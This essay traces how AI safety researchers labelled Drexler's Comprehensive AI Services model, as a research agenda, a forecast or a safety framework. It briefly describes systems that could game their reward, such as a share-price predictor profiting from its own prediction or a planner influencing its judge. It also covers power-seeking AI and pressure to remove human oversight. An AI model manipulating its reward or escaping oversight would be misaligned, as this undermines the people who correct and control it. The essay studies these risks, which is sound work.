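That week's Alignment Newsletter comes closest to calling CAIS an agenda. Shah listed the report among the highlights and again under "Technical agendas and prioritization", separate from headings such as "Agent foundations" and "Preventing bad behavior". That heading covers both research proposals and arguments about which research matters most. The report fits the second category better, since Shah wrote in the same issue that he did not know how it should affect research.

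Shah also surveyed the field that month at Beneficial AGI, the meeting in Puerto Rico where Drexler presented his comparison of agents and services. In his slides, *AGI Safety Research Agendas*, Shah asked what people were doing about AGI safety. His first answer was "What even is going on with AGI?", and his two examples were CAIS and embedded agency. Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and so cannot hold a complete model of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had made it one of its main lines of research.

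At the end, Shah counted five main avenues of research and put CAIS and MIRI's work together under "understanding AGI". His title implies that CAIS is an agenda, but this heading describes it as an attempt to work out what AGI will be like. The pairing is odd because MIRI wanted a better theory of agents, while Drexler doubted that advanced AI had to be an agent. Both lines of work come before any attempt to design a safe system, and neither appears in Shah's closing advice on how to build a helpful AGI, which concerns learning people's preferences and making systems corrigible.

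### "Like a forecast", with advice attached

Shah explained his reasoning in *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, a podcast he recorded in the month the report came out. Lucas Perry hosted it for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Shah went through the research organisations one at a time and said that FHI had "no coherent direction". He described Drexler's report as a "general worldview for predicting what AI development will look like". He thought Drexler's work was very different from MIRI's but shared its general theme of trying to figure out what was going on.

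He left most forecasting out of the overview of technical research because it affects strategy and has no clear consequences for technical work. He included CAIS because it "actually makes claims about what technical AI safety should do". Researchers need one kind of safety work if people build a single agent that optimises the world according to a utility function, and another if people build many narrow systems that interact.

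Later in the conversation, however, Shah said he was still trying to work out what CAIS implied for technical research. He had included it because of implications he could not yet spell out, which is reasonable for a forecast that would matter a great deal if true. But the other approaches he discussed gave researchers something to build or test, such as a system that learns what people want by asking them to compare pieces of its behaviour.

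Perry also asked whether agents would be an inevitable by-product of CAIS or something people would choose to build. Shah thought building them would be a choice, and that Drexler was to some extent telling people, "just don't do that". In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)* (2019), Shah said CAIS was "like a forecast for how AI will develop" and had "some prescriptive aspects", since it warned people against one dangerous design and suggested alternatives.

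When Perry asked whether CAIS was meant to be a long-term method of alignment, Shah was not sure. Some chapters of the report deal with what to do if somebody builds AGI agents after services exist, but he guessed that Drexler considered this unnecessary and thought people could rely on services forever. Shah himself treated CAIS as one scenario among several and expected the future to be a mixture of them.

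### A safety framework at DeepMind

The strongest support for treating CAIS as a competing approach to safety comes from *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, which Everitt, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind published in June 2019. They compared what they called "the most promising AGI safety frameworks". They defined a framework as a way of building or training an AI system, or of placing it in an environment so that it learns or achieves some goal, and a safety framework as one designed to highlight or address a safety problem.

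"Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams" gives CAIS its own subsection, directly after iterated amplification and debate, in which two systems argue for different answers and the one that convinces the user gets the reward. Tom Everitt was the lead author of both this paper and the 2018 literature review, which had presented Drexler's idea as a view about what AGI might be. Thirteen months later, he listed it among ways of making AGI safe.

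The researchers drew each framework as a diagram. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for the quantities a system tries to increase, and arrows for causal influence. Dotted arrows show the information available to a system when it makes a decision. A researcher can follow the arrows from a decision to the system's reward and look for unwanted routes.

One of their examples is a system that predicts share prices. If it predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week and enough people trust the prediction, the company may go bankrupt, and the system then receives the full reward for accuracy. In the diagram, an arrow runs from the prediction to the price and from the price to the reward. Developers can remove this path by rewarding the system only for its accuracy in an imagined case where nobody reads the prediction.

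In the diagram for CAIS, each service has its own decisions and rewards, and one service's output can be another's input. For example, one service might provide a model of the world, another make plans, and a third choose between them. A researcher could use such a diagram to check whether the planner can raise its score by influencing the service that judges its plans. The researchers noted that CAIS also allows services that develop and train other services, on which the model's claim to generality depends, but they drew only the simpler case without them.

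"Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams" uses diagrams that assume one or more agents are each maximising something. It acknowledges that although CAIS could be seen as a collection of agents, "the overall system does not naturally fit into this view". The diagrams can therefore represent each service's incentives, but they are much less help with the behaviour of the whole collection, which Drexler particularly wanted researchers to study. The CAIS entry is also less detailed than those around it. It explains mainly that services can be chained together, while the entry on debate explains what to train and whom to reward.

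The researchers also summarised Drexler differently from Shah, writing that in Drexler's view the main safety concern comes from large collections of AI services rather than a single agent. Read alone, this makes services seem chiefly a source of danger, whereas Shah presented them mostly as a safer route to general intelligence. Drexler's report contains both ideas.

### One model, several hypotheses

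In August 2019, Ben Cottier and Shah published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, an annotated diagram of disputed claims, with arrows showing which claims favour which approaches to safety. Drexler, Ngo and Dai commented on drafts. Cottier and Shah chose CAIS as one of the topics to focus on and split it into questions that people could answer separately. The table shortens five of these questions and gives the answers that Drexler's report implies.

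| Question in the map | Drexler's answer |
|---|---|
| Will the first AGI be best modelled as a single, unbounded, goal-directed agent? | No |
| Do such agents offer a worthwhile advantage over other broadly superintelligent systems? | No |
| With equal resources, are modular systems more competent than one integrated system? | Generally yes |
| Will AI systems still lack broad, long-term goals and a unitary, persistent form as AI research becomes automated? | Yes |
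| Is a system that improves itself more likely than automated research spread over many systems? | No |

People can combine these answers. Cottier and Shah observed that some researchers thought something like CAIS was probable but still expected an incentive to build agents, which describes both Shah and Ngo. Cottier and Shah also noted that someone could think agents more efficient but prefer to settle for services because agents were too risky or too difficult to build. That person would treat the model as advice, which would still hold even if most of the forecast were wrong.

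The map also included one of the implications for research that Shah had been unable to give in January. He and Cottier thought that how much certainty researchers needed depended strongly on whether the first AGI would be a powerful agent that resists correction. If so, researchers may need something close to a mathematical proof that it is safe. Otherwise, they have more room to make mistakes and correct them as they go. Accepting Drexler's forecast could therefore change a researcher's choice of project, though this still does not explain how to make services safe.

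One commenter noticed that all the claims on the map concerned technical AI safety. The map left out deliberate misuse and the ways AI might worsen other dangers, such as nuclear war. That limit was sensible for a diagram about alignment, but it excluded what worried Drexler most, which was how people would choose to use advanced AI.

### Forecasting or basic analysis

A reviewer who assessed AI safety organisations each year for donors covered Drexler's report on 19 December 2019 and tagged it "Forecasting". The reviewer had no tag for research agendas. Stuart Armstrong, also at FHI, had published a plan for turning a person's preferences into a utility function and titled it a research agenda, but the reviewer filed it under AI theory. The "Forecasting" tag therefore shows that the reviewer saw Drexler's report as a prediction, but it does not rule out that the report was an agenda.

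The reviewer also judged the model as a forecast, which seemed to match events to some extent, since there were many specialised AI systems. But some teams were working directly on AGI, and in machine learning a single system that does everything often ends up beating one with a hand-designed structure. The reviewer found the report as dense as *Superintelligence* and harder to summarise than most research, and recommended reading it.

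Six weeks later, in the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, Shah placed CAIS in another category, "Basic analysis of AI risk", under its own heading between a discussion of goal-directed AI and a list of arguments for worrying about AI. He presented it as a challenge to the assumption of a single agent. He added that the traditional risks might be less likely than people had thought, but that CAIS "does not necessarily suggest we will be safe", because other risks that emerge from many interacting services might be greater.

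Shah also connected the model to the older discussion of "tool AI". In 2012 the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky had contrasted systems that act for themselves with tools that offer information or designs for people to use as they like. Everitt and his co-authors had made a similar connection in 2018, when they set Drexler's view against Bostrom's and Gwern's doubts about tools. Drexler's emphasis on automated research can obscure the model's roots in this older discussion, but the idea of tool AI does not by itself explain how a collection of tools could become general.

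The forecasting entry in the short version of Shah's review covers resources for group forecasts, the speed of AI progress, and the role of computing power, but not CAIS. However, Shah warned readers not to pay too much attention to his headings. He thought AI safety work was hard to sort into groups, and he had arranged the material to put related topics next to each other.

A few months later, Shah gave a talk, *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, based on the same review, and there he did treat the model as forecasting. He went through the main problems in the field and the proposed solutions to each, but did not include CAIS among the solutions. He discussed it near the end, with two other disagreements about the future: whether AI progress would suddenly jump, and whether developers could reach powerful AI just by using more computing power. He said, "Many research agendas only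 make sense under some possible worlds", and that a researcher who came to think one of those worlds unlikely might switch to a different agenda. On this account, the question of whether services will dominate helps a researcher choose an agenda.

### Later overviews

The first large research agenda published after these reviews was Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which described 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Critch and Krueger compared their work with five related agendas that other researchers had written between 2014 and 2018, but did not include Drexler's report. The omission is only weak evidence about how they saw the report, because all five agendas were older than it.

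Critch and Krueger wrote in their preface that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Drexler discussed dangerous superintelligence throughout his report, and Critch had probably come across the report, since he thanked Bostrom and Shah for long conversations on the subject. If so, he and Krueger presumably did not regard it as a technical research agenda.

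Their subject still overlapped a good deal with Drexler's. They defined an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether people would call it a tool, an agent or a society of machines. They warned that interactions among many systems and people could cause a catastrophe. They sorted their research directions by the number of people delegating work and the number of AI systems they delegate to. The part on one person or institution delegating to many systems includes some of the research Drexler wanted on collections of services.

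One of their directions also bears on Drexler's expectation that people would keep control of high-level strategy. Critch and Krueger proposed looking for "human-compatible equilibria", economic and social roles in which nobody would have much reason to replace a person with software. They thought such roles might be hard to find because people are slower than software, may make worse decisions, and are harder to trust in some dealings, since others can't inspect their minds. They suggested starting with a simple game in which each player submits a program to act for them, and asking when a model of a human being would be worth keeping. For each direction, they gave a motivating scenario, a way to begin, and possible harmful side effects. Drexler had also listed research topics, but not in this form.

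Wiki editors at the EA Forum edited their entry on the model between December 2020 and January 2022. They called it "an approach to understanding superintelligence", which is close to Shah's "understanding AGI" and makes no claim about research. They were less careful in explaining services, which they described as systems whose abilities keep growing and may or may not come to include acting as an agent. In Drexler's model, the whole collection of services keeps expanding, while each service has a limited job. A reader who learned the term from the wiki could picture something much closer to a general agent that happens not to be acting as one.

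Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the report more critically in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first drafted in 2021. His argument concerns systems with advanced capabilities that make and carry out plans and understand the world well enough to see how they could gain power. He thought the strongest reason to expect people to build such systems was their usefulness, and he cited Drexler's chapter on the lack of compelling value in AGI agents as an opposing view. But he noted that many of Drexler's arguments were about agents that improve themselves or have unlimited goals, neither of which his own argument required.

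Carlsmith also borrowed the idea of modular systems, but used it to show that a combination of systems can pursue a goal that none of them pursues alone. In one example, a company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan will affect earnings, and another generates plans that should score well. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. Together they try to maximise the company's earnings within the law, as their designers intended. Carlsmith credited the example to a suggestion by the researcher Ben Garfinkel and said that Drexler's report had similar ones.

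This is a stronger version of the worry that services might accidentally turn into an agent, because it does not depend on an accident. Carlsmith thought humans could do some of the jobs in such a system and act as a check on it. But he expected pressure to remove them as they became slower than everything around them, and he cited Drexler's chapter on human oversight for the opposing view. He wrote that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if systems that plan and understand power turned out not to be uniquely useful. He used Drexler's report as one side of a dispute about incentives rather than as a research programme.

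### Which label fits

| Date | Where the model appears | Label or treatment | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Everitt and colleagues, literature review | "Alternate Views", under "Understanding AGI" | A way of thinking about AI |
| January 2019 | Shah, post on goal-directed behaviour | One of several "potential models" for AI systems | A design |
| January 2019 | Alignment Newsletter | "Technical agendas and prioritization" | An agenda, or a reason to choose one |
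| January 2019 | Shah, slides | "What even is going on with AGI?" | A way of thinking, in a list of agendas |
| 2019 | Future of Life Institute, podcast | "Like a forecast", with "prescriptive aspects" | A forecast with advice |
| June 2019 | Everitt and colleagues, DeepMind paper | A safety framework | A design |
| August 2019 | *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* | Several separate hypotheses | A forecast |
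| December 2019 | Annual review for donors | "Forecasting" | A forecast |
| January 2020 | *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* | "Basic analysis of AI risk" | A way of thinking about AI |
| 2020 | Shah, talk | A forecasting disagreement | A forecast |
| 2020 to 2022 | EA Forum wiki | "An approach to understanding superintelligence" | A way of thinking about AI |
| 2021 | *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | A source of disagreement about the usefulness of agents | A forecast |

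These labels are not independent judgements, since Shah wrote or helped to write seven of the twelve sources and Everitt led the work on two more. The labels also depended on the occasion. Shah filed the model under agendas when he was sorting a week's reading, and under forecasting when he was telling an audience how to choose between agendas.

The newsletter heading and the title of Shah's slides are the best evidence for calling CAIS a research agenda, and the DeepMind paper supports the related idea that it is a rival approach to safety. None of these sources sets out problems from Drexler's model that a researcher could start solving. Kovařík's group, which wanted to work on CAIS, had to spend its time finding out what the problems were.

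The word "alternative" has better support. Everitt and his co-authors used a form of it in 2018, and Shah presented services as an alternative to building goal-directed systems. Drexler himself wrote in 2023 that his report had offered an alternative framework. He believed people had given too much weight to the idea that superintelligence means a superintelligent agent, and that this had "skewed the balance of alignment research".

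But he described his reframing as "additive rather than subtractive" and said that he was assuming, not debating, that worries about agents were important. He wanted researchers to also consider another kind of system, one that could reach superintelligent abilities in a more transparent and manageable form. Considering such systems would draw attention to different risks and offer more ways of dealing with familiar ones.

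Drexler also wrote in 2023 that, in the world his model anticipated, dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". This counts against Shah's guess on the podcast that Drexler expected people to be able to rely on services forever. It fits better with the earlier reports by Baumann and Alexander that somebody would probably build an agent and the world should be ready for it.

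The 2023 statement sounds milder than the report, in which Drexler wanted services to get perhaps the greater share of attention. Researchers can add services to their picture of advanced AI without giving anything up, but time they spend studying services is time taken from other work. Hardly anyone was studying services in 2019, so a few more people could have started without taking much from other work, but giving services the greater share would have meant moving a large part of the field.
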